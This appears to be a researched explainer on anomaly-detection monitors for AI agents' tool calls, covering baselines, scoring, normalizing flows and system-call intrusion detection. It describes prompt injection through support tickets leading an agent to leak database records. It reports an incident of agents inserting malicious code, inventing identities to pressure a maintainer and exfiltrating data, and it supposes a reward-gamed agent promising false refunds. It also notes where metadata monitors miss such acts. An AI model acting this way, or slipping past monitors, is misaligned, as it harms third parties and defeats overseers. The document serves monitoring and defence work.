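# Statistical models fitted to runtime traces as monitors of AI agents' tool use

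## What does it mean to watch an agent with a statistical model?

Anomaly detection means describing how a system normally behaves and then looking for behaviour that does not fit the description. Engineers have applied it to computers since at least the 1980s. They fit a statistical model to records of running software and treat improbable behaviour as a possible sign of a fault or an attack. Researchers and cloud companies now apply the same idea to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A tool is an outside function, such as a database query or a mail client. A tool call is one request to a tool, consisting of the tool's name and arguments, together with the response.

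Microsoft already sells a security service that "determines a baseline for an agent's normal activity" and flags an agent that opens unfamiliar resources or signs in more often than usual. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a separate baseline for each agent because generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections. For a customer-support agent, it suggests tracking the volume of outgoing email and the retrieval of data across customers.

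### A support agent and its log

Consider such an agent, answering enquiries for a software company. It has four tools. `search_tickets` finds tickets, which are the stored messages from customers; `read_ticket` opens one; `reply` sends an answer to the customer; and `export_data` writes customer records to a file. A customer complains of a double charge, and the agent deals with the complaint in five calls:

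| Call | Tool | Arguments | Response | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_tickets` | customer 4417, open | one ticket, 90212 | 0.4 KB |
| 2 | `read_ticket` | 90212 | "I see two charges for May" | 1.1 KB |
| 3 | `search_tickets` | "two charges", solved | six tickets | 2.3 KB |
| 4 | `read_ticket` | 88140 | an earlier case and its solution | 1.6 KB |
| 5 | `reply` | 90212, text of the answer | sent | 0.1 KB |

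These calls, in order, make up one session, and the stored record of them is a trace. Real logs hold somewhat more. The platform in *BekchiAI* (2026), for example, also logs the start of the session, each call to the language model with its length and delay, and the outcome. Logs often lack the agent's reasoning. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) collects its traces at a gateway, a relay that tool traffic passes through, because whoever monitors an agent may have no access to its prompts or internal reasoning.

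The table contains both metadata (tool names, order, sizes and counts) and content (the text of the arguments and responses). If the agent had sent the customer a rude or false answer of about the same length, the metadata would look the same, so a monitor that used only metadata would not detect the problem.

### From log to alarm

Any monitor of this kind works in four steps: record traces, fit a baseline, score new behaviour, and raise an alarm above a threshold.

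*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) writes a session as a sequence τ = (s₁, …, sₘ). Each step sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ) holds the tool name, the arguments and the observation, which is whatever the tool returned. Failed calls belong in the sequence too. The Python library *agentnorm*, which monitors agents in this way, keeps them because they show when an agent repeatedly tries a tool it lacks or retries a refused action.

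The baseline is a model of normal behaviour fitted to past traces. A very simple one counts which tool follows which. Suppose the support agent followed `read_ticket` with another call 1,000 times in its past sessions. The next call was `reply` 700 times, `search_tickets` 250 times, `read_ticket` again 45 times, and `export_data` 5 times. Dividing by 1,000 gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.25, 0.045 and 0.005.

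A monitor scores an observation by its surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the baseline gives it. With natural logarithms, the four possible next calls have surprises of 0.36, 1.39, 3.10 and 5.30. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, their logarithms add, so the surprise of a whole session is the sum of the surprises of its steps. This sum grows with the length of the session, so a monitor may instead use the average or the largest single value.

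The monitor raises an alarm when the session's score f(τ) reaches a threshold θ. Suppose the score is the largest single surprise in the session and the threshold is 5. The logged session raises no alarm, because after the agent reads a ticket, a search scores 1.39 and a reply scores 0.36, and reading a ticket after a search is also routine. A session in which the agent reads a ticket and then exports data scores 5.30 and raises an alarm, even if the customer properly asked for a copy of their records. The baseline measures only rarity, so in Abbasi and colleagues' set-up an analyst judges whether the rare event is harmful, after receiving the alert when the session has finished. A monitor that scores each call as it happens could in principle stop the export, but it would have to decide using less of the trace.

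The demonstration that comes with *agentnorm* works the same way but gives several scores. After fitting on 300 normal runs, the library scored an attempt to smuggle data out. The amount of data returned scored 7.98 against a threshold of 2.17, the order of calls scored 3.61 against 0, and two further checks fired because the agent had used an unfamiliar tool and accessed another customer's data. Separate scores let an engineer see which pattern broke. The attempt set off four of the library's five detectors (the fifth monitors the number of calls in a run), so the demonstration illustrates the mechanism but hardly tests it.

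Unlike a fitted baseline, written rules need no past sessions, because a person states in advance what the agent may not do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) expresses such rules as logical formulas over the trace, which do not cover the meaning of free text. A second language model reading the log can judge meaning, including whether an action serves the user's request, whereas a baseline measures how common the action has been. The methods can also be combined. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service in which lightweight statistical detectors pick out unusual sessions and a reasoning-based analysis then judges only those.

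### How good is a monitor?

Suppose the company tries its monitor on 1,000 harmless sessions and 10 harmful ones, and it raises an alarm in 20 of the harmless sessions and 8 of the harmful ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alarm, here 8 in 10, or 80%. The share of alarms that are false depends on both rates and on how rare harmful sessions are.

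Lowering the threshold can catch more harmful sessions but also cause more false alarms, while an infinitely high threshold produces no false alarms and catches nothing. *agentnorm*'s developers measured this tradeoff by planting anomalies in 2,400 synthetic runs held out from fitting. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless runs, the monitor caught every use of a tool the agent had never used before. It caught a single response of 100 times the usual size in 69.3% of cases, and one of ten times the usual size in 4.8%. Allowing false alarms on 20% of runs raised that last figure to only 30.7%, because response sizes vary so widely in normal work that a tenfold jump is not very surprising.

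A strict threshold also takes a fair amount of data to set. To limit false alarms to one in 500 harmless runs, the library needs at least 500 such runs for calibration. With fewer, it warns the user that the true false-positive rate will exceed the target.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful sessions score 5.3 and 2.1, and three harmless ones score 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1. The harmful session scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator still has to pick a threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold.

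### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

Descriptions of these models often use the word "hierarchical", and it has two quite separate meanings.

In a compositional hierarchy, small models of a program's parts are connected in the same way as the parts themselves. Thaller (2018) proposed this for ordinary software under the name Probabilistic Software Modeling, using the program's code to determine the connections. A version for the support agent might have one small model of how much data `export_data` returns, another of how long replies are, and a third that links the tools by the order in which the agent calls them. Liu and colleagues use "hierarchy" in a related sense. They sort tools into levels by the order of calls in past traces, and treat the order of tools on the same level as interchangeable.

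Partial pooling estimates each agent's behaviour from its own data and the data of similar agents, giving the group more weight when the agent has little data of its own. Suppose the software company runs one copy of the support agent for each of many client firms, and 0.5% of sessions across all copies include an export. A new copy has completed 20 sessions, one of them with an export. Its own rate is 5%, but that is based on a single event. The group's rate is based on far more data, but this client may really need more exports. If the group's rate is given the same weight as 100 of the copy's own sessions, the pooled estimate is (1 + 0.5) / (20 + 100), or 1.25%. Once the copy has completed 2,000 sessions, 100 of them with exports, the same formula gives (100 + 0.5) / (2,000 + 100), or 4.8%, and the group's rate has little effect. A real model estimates the group's weight, set at 100 sessions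 here, from how much the copies differ from one another.

A monitor can have either kind of hierarchy without the other, so evidence that partial pooling helps with new agents, for example, is not evidence that an agent's behaviour breaks down neatly into parts.

### Two assumptions

The structure assumption is that behaviour divides into fixed parts with stable links, so that a small model of each part suffices. There is good reason to believe this of an ordinary program, because a programmer wrote the functions and specified which function calls which. Thaller requires a programming language with this kind of structure. The support agent also has fixed parts, its four tools, but no code prescribes their order. The language model chooses each call based on the text it has read so far. Small models may describe the agent well if most enquiries lead it through a few routines, such as search,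 read and reply, but they may not if every unusual complaint leads to a new path. A narrow job presumably favours routines, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) expects AI systems to do more specialised tasks than human employees do.

Stationarity is the assumption that the process generating behaviour is the same when the monitor is used as when it was fitted. This assumption can fail if the company switches the support agent to a newer language model, rewords its instructions or gives it a fifth tool, for refunds. It can also fail if the agent stays the same but a billing error fills the queue with a kind of complaint it has rarely handled. Any of these changes could raise the surprise scores without an attack, because the baseline was fitted to the earlier agent or workload.

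### What an operator may want to catch

An operator may be looking for a malfunction, an agent that an outsider has taken over, or an agent that misbehaves of its own accord. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), an industry list of security risks, has separate entries for these, which it calls cascading failures, goal hijack and rogue agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar distinction based on which actor, if any, has bad intent.

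A malfunctioning support agent might open the same ticket forty times, pass an invalid ticket number, or keep searching after it has solved the problem. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort such errors into failure at the task, needless steps, and carrying on when the agent should have stopped. They point out that these errors do not always make the task fail at once, so a check of the final answer can miss them. Loops and repeated calls show up clearly in the counts and order of calls, but a wrong answer reached through faulty reasoning in the usual number of steps leaves no sign in the metadata.

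A takeover usually happens by prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. Support tickets suit this attack because anyone can write one. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discussed a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant reads customers' messages while holding database access that bypasses the usual restrictions on who may see which rows. The database company Supabase confirms in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* that planted instructions could make the agent fetch private data and write it into a field the attacker could see.

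In the support agent's log, such an attack might appear as search, read, export, reply, with other customers' records in the reply. The main argument for monitoring tool calls is that a hijacked agent "has to act through its tools", as Abbasi and colleagues put it. The success rate of injections varies. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in its coding product. Willison reported this result with some reservations, and Abbasi and colleagues point to benchmarks on which injections still succeed against current models at rates too high to ignore.

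The remaining case has no outside attacker. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a hacking exercise, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone; it was trying to complete its task. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic. Unusual behaviour did reveal the agent, but only after three days and through a channel that few ordinary tasks would use.

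A support agent's misbehavior could be much harder to notice. If the company rewards it for closing tickets quickly, it might learn to promise refunds that will never arrive. It would still search, read and reply, as it does in hundreds of honest sessions, so very little of this would look unusual against a baseline built on metadata.

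## How is a hierarchical probabilistic model fitted to a running program?

A program in an object-oriented language such as Java is made up of classes, which describe kinds of object, fields, which hold an object's data, and methods, which are functions that read and change that data. The compositional hierarchy that Thaller proposed has a small model for each part. *Probabilistic Software Modeling* (Thaller, Linsbauer and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into exact rules and a working prototype.

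### From source code to a network of models

The example is the Nutrition Advisor, a web program that takes a person's height and weight and returns a line of dietary advice. The `Servlet` class receives the request and creates a `Person`. The method `NutritionAdvisor.advice` reads the person's height and weight and passes them to `BmiService.bmi`, which returns the body mass index (BMI), the weight in kilograms divided by the square of the height in metres. In one recorded request, a height of 168.59 cm and a weight of 69.54 kg give a BMI of 24.466, and the program outputs that the person is healthy.

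Fitting starts with static analysis, which means reading the source code without running it. A tool lists the classes, fields and methods, and finds which methods call one another and which fields each method uses. These results determine the network's structure, with an empty model at every node. The tool ignores the individual statements inside a method, which keeps the approach workable for large programs.

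The developers then run the program with added code that records an event whenever the program calls a method or reads or writes a field. The prototype sorts these events into one table per method. Each row of the table for `bmi` holds a height, a weight and the BMI that the method returned for them. The prototype then fits a density model to each table.

A fitted network can also simulate the program. In one demonstration, Thaller and colleagues restricted the model of the `Servlet` method to requests from women and passed the resulting heights and weights to the later models. The BMI distribution shifted accordingly, although only the `Servlet` method has access to the person's gender.

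### What goes into each model

The rules specify which variables each model contains. In every model, C stands for the method that made the call or used the field.

- For a field, the model is P(R, W | C), where R is the values that the program reads from the field and W the values it writes.
- For a method, it is P(Pa, Inv, R, W, Ret | C). Pa is the method's parameters, Inv the results it gets from other methods, R and W the fields it reads and writes, and Ret the value it returns.
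- For a class, it is the joint distribution of all the class's fields, again given C. For `Person`, this covers how height and weight vary together.

A method's model is a joint distribution that does not distinguish inputs from outputs, so a developer can use it to find the likely BMI for a given height and weight, or the likely weights for a given BMI. The three kinds of model overlap because a method's model already contains the fields that the method uses, so the prototype fits models only for methods.

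Conditioning on the caller matters when several parts of a program call the same method. Suppose an adviser for adults and an adviser for adolescents both call `bmi`. A weight of 45 kg may be common in calls from the adolescent adviser and rare in calls from the adult one. A model that ignored the caller would mix the two groups and might miss an adult record with a child's weight. *Finding Likely Errors with Bayesian Specifications* (Murali, Chaudhuri and Jermaine, 2017) describes a similar problem in models of how programs use code libraries, where a single distribution over mixed usage patterns misjudges programs that follow only one pattern.

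### How the model scores an observation

Weight is a continuous quantity, so the probability of any exact value is zero. The model gives a density, which is probability per unit of weight. If the density at 70 kg is 0.04 per kilogram, the probability of a weight between 69.5 and 70.5 kg is about 0.04. For continuous quantities, surprise is the negative logarithm of the density.

The prototype estimates densities with Real NVP, a method that Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, developed for images. Real NVP is a normalizing flow: a neural network learns an invertible function f that turns the data x into a variable z with a simple known distribution. This is usually a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

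p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det(∂f(x)/∂x)|

The first factor is the density of the transformed point under the Gaussian. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. With a single variable, this second factor is the slope of f. For example, if weights follow a Gaussian with a mean of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 10 kg, then f(x) = (x − 70)/10 turns them into a standard Gaussian, and the slope is 1/10. At 70 kg the standard Gaussian density is 0.399, so the density of the weight is 0.399 × 1/10 = 0.0399 per kilogram.

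With many variables, the second factor is the determinant of a large matrix of derivatives, which is normally expensive to compute. Real NVP avoids the expense by building f from simple steps called coupling layers. Each layer splits the variables into two groups, leaves x₁ alone and changes x₂:

y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are neural networks that set the scale and the shift. To invert the layer, one subtracts t(x₁) and divides by exp(s(x₁)). Since y₁ does not depend on x₂, the matrix of derivatives is triangular, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. The calculation does not use the derivatives of s or t, so these networks can be as complicated as the data require. The next layer swaps the groups, so every variable changes at some point. The prototype uses six layers.

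A joint model can detect unusual combinations of values that are not unusual individually. Suppose heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, weights are as before, and the two are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6. After standardisation, which rescales each variable to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single coupling layer with exp(s) = 1.25 and t = −0.75x₁ describes them exactly. The surprise is 2.11 for a person of 180 cm and 76 kg, and 2.84 for a person of 156 cm and 56 kg, but 5.24 for a person of 180 cm and 56 kg.

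### The study of four Java programs

Thaller and colleagues applied the prototype to the Nutrition Advisor and to three larger open-source programs.

| Program | Purpose | Lines of code | Events recorded | Models fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition Advisor | dietary advice | 154 | 30,008 | 4 |
| Structurizr | diagrams of software | 9,941 | 94,341 | 50 |
| jLatexmath | display of formulas | 21,369 | 7,792,616 | 146 |
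| PMD | checking of Java code | 89,349 | 16,951,767 | 574 |

The four programs contain 27,804 code elements, counting classes, fields, parameters and methods. Only 6,002 (22%) produced any of the roughly 24.9 million events. Just 914 (3.29%) took ten or more distinct values, and the researchers conclude that these elements generate most of the variety in the programs' behaviour. A monitor could therefore cover most of what changes with a small number of models. However, fewer than half of the 914 elements held numbers or text. Most of the others held references (pointers to other objects), which the prototype does not model.

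The 774 fitted models are small. The median model has four variables and 151 observations. Its average surprise was −3.95 on both the training data and the tenth of the data held back for testing, so the models showed no sign of having memorised their training data. (Surprise is negative when the density exceeds 1.) Fitting all of them took about three hours on one desktop computer.

The held-back data came from the same runs as the training data, though, and some of those runs were narrow. PMD only checked the 154 lines of the Nutrition Advisor, and Structurizr and jLatexmath ran examples from their own documentation. The matching scores show that the models describe these runs well, but they give little evidence of how the models would score the same programs on other work.

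A comparison of generated data with real data showed two flaws in the models. For variables with a few fixed categories, the models spread some probability from common categories to neighbouring ones. For continuous variables with separate clusters, the models sometimes joined the clusters. Both flaws could hide anomalies, because a value between two clusters would receive a fairly high density even if it never occurs in normal operation.

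The method has other limits:

- The program must run, and it must have a reasonably clear structure. Large methods that do several jobs make the models less useful.
- The data that trigger the program must be realistic. Thaller notes that arbitrary inputs can still reveal how the parts interact, but the fitted distributions may not match real use.
- The models lose the order of items in a list. The prototype treats a list of two items as two separate values of the same variable.

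Thaller and colleagues suggested anomaly detection as one of several applications but did not test it. In one illustration, they replaced the Nutrition Advisor's BMI component with a version that used imperial units, and a standard statistical test on the old and new values detected that the returned BMI had changed. But they measured no false-positive rate or recall, because evaluating applications was outside the study's scope. The study supports the claim that such models can reproduce a program's recorded behaviour, which is necessary for a good monitor but far from sufficient.

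### Density and probability

Thaller suggests that an anomaly detector could raise an alarm when P(Weight = x) < 0.1, and the 2019 paper suggests the same rule with a small threshold p. Neither paper includes the following check of the rule.

If weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg, the bell curve's highest density is 0.04. This is below the rule's threshold of 0.1, so the rule flags everyone, even a person of exactly average weight. If the program stored the same weights in tonnes, the rule would flag almost nobody. On standardised data, the highest density is 0.399 and the density falls below 0.1 beyond 1.66 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule flags about 9.6% of normally distributed values.

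| Unit of weight | Standard deviation | Highest density | Normal weights flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| kilograms | 10 | 0.04 | 100% |
| standard deviations | 1 | 0.399 | 9.6% |
| tonnes | 0.01 | 39.9 | 0.05% |

The people are the same in each row. The rule treats a density as a probability, but a density becomes a probability only when integrated over a region, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. The prototype does standardise its data, but a fixed threshold still fails once a model has several variables. For four independent standardised Gaussian variables, the highest density is 0.025, so the rule would again flag everything. Yet the median model in the study had an average surprise of −3.95, which corresponds to a density of about 52, far above the threshold.

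The usual remedy is to choose the threshold from data. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes choosing the threshold that gives a desired false-positive rate on data not used for fitting. The choice of unit then doesn't matter, because switching from kilograms to tonnes multiplies every density by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

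Other changes of scale alter the ranking, even when the model is perfect. Suppose a method returns files, and the logarithm of their size in kilobytes follows a standard Gaussian. Compare a file of 0.14 KB with one of 2.7 KB. If the model uses sizes in kilobytes, the densities are about 0.40 and 0.09, so the larger file looks more anomalous. If it uses logarithms, the densities are about 0.05 and 0.24, so the smaller file looks more anomalous, even though both models contain the same information about the files.

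Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a much more general version of this result. Under weak assumptions, an invertible change of scale can give every point the same density or rank the points by density in any order. They argue that whether an event is anomalous should not depend on how someone chose to record it, and conclude that density-based detection relies on hidden assumptions that its users should state. An engineer may have good reasons to prefer one scale, for instance because file sizes vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts. But those reasons come from knowledge of the program, and a better density model cannot supply them. The problem affects only continuous quantities, because a model of discrete events, such as which of four tools an agent will call next, gives probabilities, which do not depend on the unit of measurement.

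### Unfamiliar data with high density

Normalizing flows can also rate unfamiliar data as more normal than the kind they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with images. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers that it had never seen. The average surprise per colour value, measured in bits per dimension, was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Real NVP, another flow, behaved the same way. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more normal.

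An equation that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work helps explain this. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q that of unfamiliar data, and p the fitted density. Then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side is positive when normal data have the higher log density on average. On the right, KL measures how badly the model matches each distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied the data are. A well-fitted model makes KL(P‖p) small, while KL(Q‖p) is large for data that differ from the training set. But if the unfamiliar data are much less varied than the normal data, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh KL(Q‖p). For example, photographs of house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles.

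The same thing could happen in the Nutrition Advisor. Suppose a faulty web form sends 70 kg as everyone's weight. With the heights and weights from the earlier example, the average surprise is 2.61 for normal requests and 2.40 for faulty ones. The fault makes the data look more normal because it puts every weight in the middle of the bell curve. No threshold on the surprise of single requests would reliably catch it, but simply comparing last week's weights with this week's would.

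Kirichenko and colleagues trace part of the problem to the coupling layers. To make an image likely, a layer has to predict some of the pixels from the others, and the easiest way is to copy neighbouring colours. Copying works on nearly any picture, so the flow assigns a high density to unfamiliar pictures too. Detection improved when they changed the layers to discourage copying, and when they trained flows on features that describe an image's content instead of on raw pixels.

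Kim and Yoon instead add random noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that a separate pretrained network rates as less similar to the training set. This restored the expected ranking across ten pairs of image collections. It worked about as well when they removed the image and gave the flow only the noise. In this version, all the information about whether the image was familiar comes from the pretrained network.

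Results on images may not carry over to program data, which have far fewer variables. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared flows with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. They trained each detector on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the runner-up. It ranked anomalies as more normal than normal data on only one dataset, about yeast proteins, where most of the other detectors also did worse than guessing. They attribute the difference from images to weaker links between columns and to the smaller number of columns, usually below 100, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

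These results are encouraging for an approach whose median model has four variables. They also suggest that a complicated flow may be unnecessary, since NICE, a simpler predecessor of Real NVP, outperformed Real NVP on average. However, the variables in a program can be tightly linked, as in the table for `bmi`, where the BMI follows exactly from the height and weight. Kim and colleagues found that most of the datasets on which the flow did less well had strongly related columns, so their average may overstate how well a flow would fit methods like `bmi`.

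### Follow-up studies on faults and clones

The same group came closest to testing anomaly detection in *Towards Fault Localization via Probabilistic Software Modeling* (Thaller, Linsbauer and colleagues, 2020), a short study of fault localisation, which means finding the part of a program that causes an error. They fitted models to 3,000 requests to the Nutrition Advisor, then planted two faults and calculated the average log density of the new data under the old models.

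The first fault was a typing error that stored each person's weight as a negative number. The weight passed to the method that creates a `Person` had an average log density of −2.17, which is normal, but the weight the method stored had one of −49.49. (The published table labels this row as height, but the text makes clear that it is the weight.) The fault must therefore lie inside that method. `advice`, which reads the stored weight, also scored as abnormal, so the network showed both where the error began and how far it spread. This is an advantage of modelling each part separately, because a single score for the whole program would have shown only that something was wrong.

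The second fault also came from mixed units, with one team using metres and the other inches. The height and weight passed to `bmi` looked normal, but the BMI it returned had a log density of −13.22.

The study demonstrates the method on two blatant faults in one small program. The researchers report no false-positive rate on harmless changes, and they acknowledge that the method also flags changes developers make on purpose. They describe their threshold of −3 as allowing one false alarm in 1,000, but this again treats a density as a probability. For a single standardised Gaussian value, the natural logarithm of the density falls below −3 about 4% of the time. The study averages over many requests, which would make false alarms much rarer, but the stated rate does not follow from the threshold. The test also looks only for unusually low densities, so it would miss the web form that sends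 70 kg for everyone.

The group's most thorough follow-up is on detecting clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing. A loop and a recursive function that both compute factorials are clones even if they share no text. *Towards Semantic Clone Detection via Probabilistic Software Modeling* (Thaller, Linsbauer and Egyed, 2020) reports a pilot with eight well-known algorithms. Their method found 79.7% of the clone pairs on average, and 99.1% of the pairs it flagged were real clones.

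In *Semantic Clone Detection via Probabilistic Software Modeling*, Thaller, Linsbauer and Egyed (2020) then tested the method on 108 implementations of 13 problems, ten of them from a programming competition. These form 5,778 pairs, including 458 clones. Every implementation of a problem received the same inputs. A pair counted as a clone if it passed three filters: the data types had to match, the recorded values had to be similar under a standard statistical test, and each program's flow model had to give a high enough likelihood when compared with the other's. Across the five best settings, the method found 93.6% of the clones with no false positives.

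Most of that success came from the simpler filters. In the best setting, comparing data types removed 3,816 of the 5,320 pairs that were not clones, and comparing recorded values removed another 1,454. The flow models removed the last 50 but also rejected 14 real clones. They raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect agreement with the correct answers, 0 is chance) by only 0.039, to 0.975. The models are useful if avoiding false positives is important, but this study gives little reason to think that a monitor needs a flow model when it can compare recorded values directly.

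The method in the clone study loses the order of lists. It therefore treats a program that sorts numbers in ascending order and one that sorts them in descending order as clones, because both return the same numbers. Thaller and colleagues suggest modelling whole sequences instead, but they expect this to be difficult.

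## How well have such models found attacks and faults in ordinary software?

Thaller and colleagues tested their models on two planted faults and did not measure a false-positive rate. By then, security researchers had spent two decades testing simpler models on real programs and real attacks. Most of those simpler models used either the system calls a program makes or the lines it writes to a log.

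### Short sequences of system calls

A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program can do little damage without system calls, much as an agent can do little without its tools. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built a baseline from the order of these calls and ignored their arguments and timing.

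Their method slides a window along a trace and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. Suppose a normal trace is `open, read, read, write, close`, and the window covers each call and the two after it. The baseline is then this table:

| Call | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read` | `read` |
| `read` | `read`, `write` | `write`, `close` |
| `write` | `close` | |

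If an attacker makes the program run another program instead of writing its output, the trace becomes `open, read, read, execve, close`, where `execve` is the call that runs a program. This trace has seven pairs within the window, four of them one step apart and three two steps apart. Three of the seven are missing from the table: `read` with `execve` one step later, `read` with `execve` two steps later, and `execve` with `close` one step later. The mismatch rate is 3/7, or 43%.

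Harmless traces can mismatch too. If the file is short enough for the program to read it in one call, the trace is `open, read, write, close`, and one of the five pairs is new (`open` with `write` two steps later). The baseline therefore needs examples of every normal variation.

Forrest and colleagues produced these variations themselves for `sendmail`, a mail program that ran with administrator rights. They sent 112 artificial messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding. The messages caused over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the table had only about 1,500 entries. In one run they plotted, almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. When they scored other common programs against the `sendmail` table, roughly 5% to 32% of comparisons were mismatches.

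Successful attacks on `sendmail` gave mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%, and an attack on the printing program `lpr` gave 1.4%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, gave 1.8%, higher than the rate for some attacks. The researchers set no threshold and reported no false-positive rate. Normal messages from their own test set produced almost no mismatches, but they had not yet tried the method on a working mail server, where an attack at 0.3% would stand out only if normal mail stayed well below that rate.

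They expected the method to work because a program's code rarely changes and its system calls sit at fixed places in the code. The small table for `sendmail` supports this structure assumption. They also expected to miss any attack that leads the program through its usual code, such as an intruder logging in with a stolen password.

### Four models compared

In 1999, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, used far more realistic data, including 71,760 `sendmail` traces from a working mail server. They compared four kinds of baseline:

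- A table of all six-call sequences in the training data. Any other sequence is a mismatch.
- The same table, but with very rare sequences (under 0.001% of the training data) also counted as mismatches.
- A set of learned rules that predict the last call in a sequence from the earlier ones.
- A hidden Markov model. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. In a hidden Markov model the states are unobserved, and each state has its own probabilities for the calls the program may make. One state might correspond to copying a file, for example, with `read` and `write` both likely.

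The first three methods looked at how many of the last 20 sequences were mismatches, because real intrusions tended to produce mismatches in clusters.

With suitable thresholds, the two tables and the hidden Markov model each detected 96.9% of the intrusions on average, missing only two traces, both from a tampered version of the `login` program. The rules detected 95.3%. The hidden Markov model had the best overall accuracy, but training it on the largest dataset took about two months, compared with a few hours for each of the other methods. Using a more powerful model gained little, because the results differed more between programs than between methods. False-positive rates varied by orders of magnitude between programs.

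The table that treated rare sequences as suspicious did consistently worse than the other methods. Some programs repeat the same few calls thousands of times, which makes their other normal behaviour look rare by comparison. Any monitor that flags improbable behaviour could have the same problem.

The researchers counted each wrong decision as a false positive. A typical trace involves around a thousand decisions, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean a false alarm in nearly every trace. They counted detections much more generously, since an alarm during any one of the 1,001 print jobs in the `lpr` attack counted as a success. The reported percentages are therefore not recall and false-positive rates per session.

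### Models of the arguments

Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of data matters more than the choice of model. The most obvious data they left out were the system calls' arguments. `open` looks the same in a table of call sequences whether the program opens a mailbox or the password file. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) proposed modelling the arguments as well, and *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) gave a fuller account. This work is the closest precedent for a monitor that scores the content of an agent's tool calls.

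Their system keeps a separate profile for each system call that each program uses. It applies up to four models to the arguments:

- **Length.** Attacks often put unusually long strings into arguments.
- **Characters.** The model sorts the frequencies of the characters in a string. In "passwd", one character makes up a third of the string and four others a sixth each. A string of machine code has a very different profile.
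- **Structure.** The model reduces a string to its pattern, so `/etc/passwd` becomes slash, lowercase, slash, lowercase.
- **Known values.** Some arguments take only a few values, such as the identity of the user a web server runs as. Any new value is suspicious.

The length model uses Chebyshev's inequality. If past strings have mean length μ and variance σ², the probability of a string at least as long as l, for l above the mean, is at most

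σ² / (l − μ)²

Suppose file paths average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 5. For a path of 40 characters, the bound is 25/400, or about 6%. For one of 220 characters, it is 25/40,000, or about 0.06%. The inequality holds for any distribution with that mean and variance. It also bounds a probability rather than a density, which avoids the problem with units in Thaller's rule.

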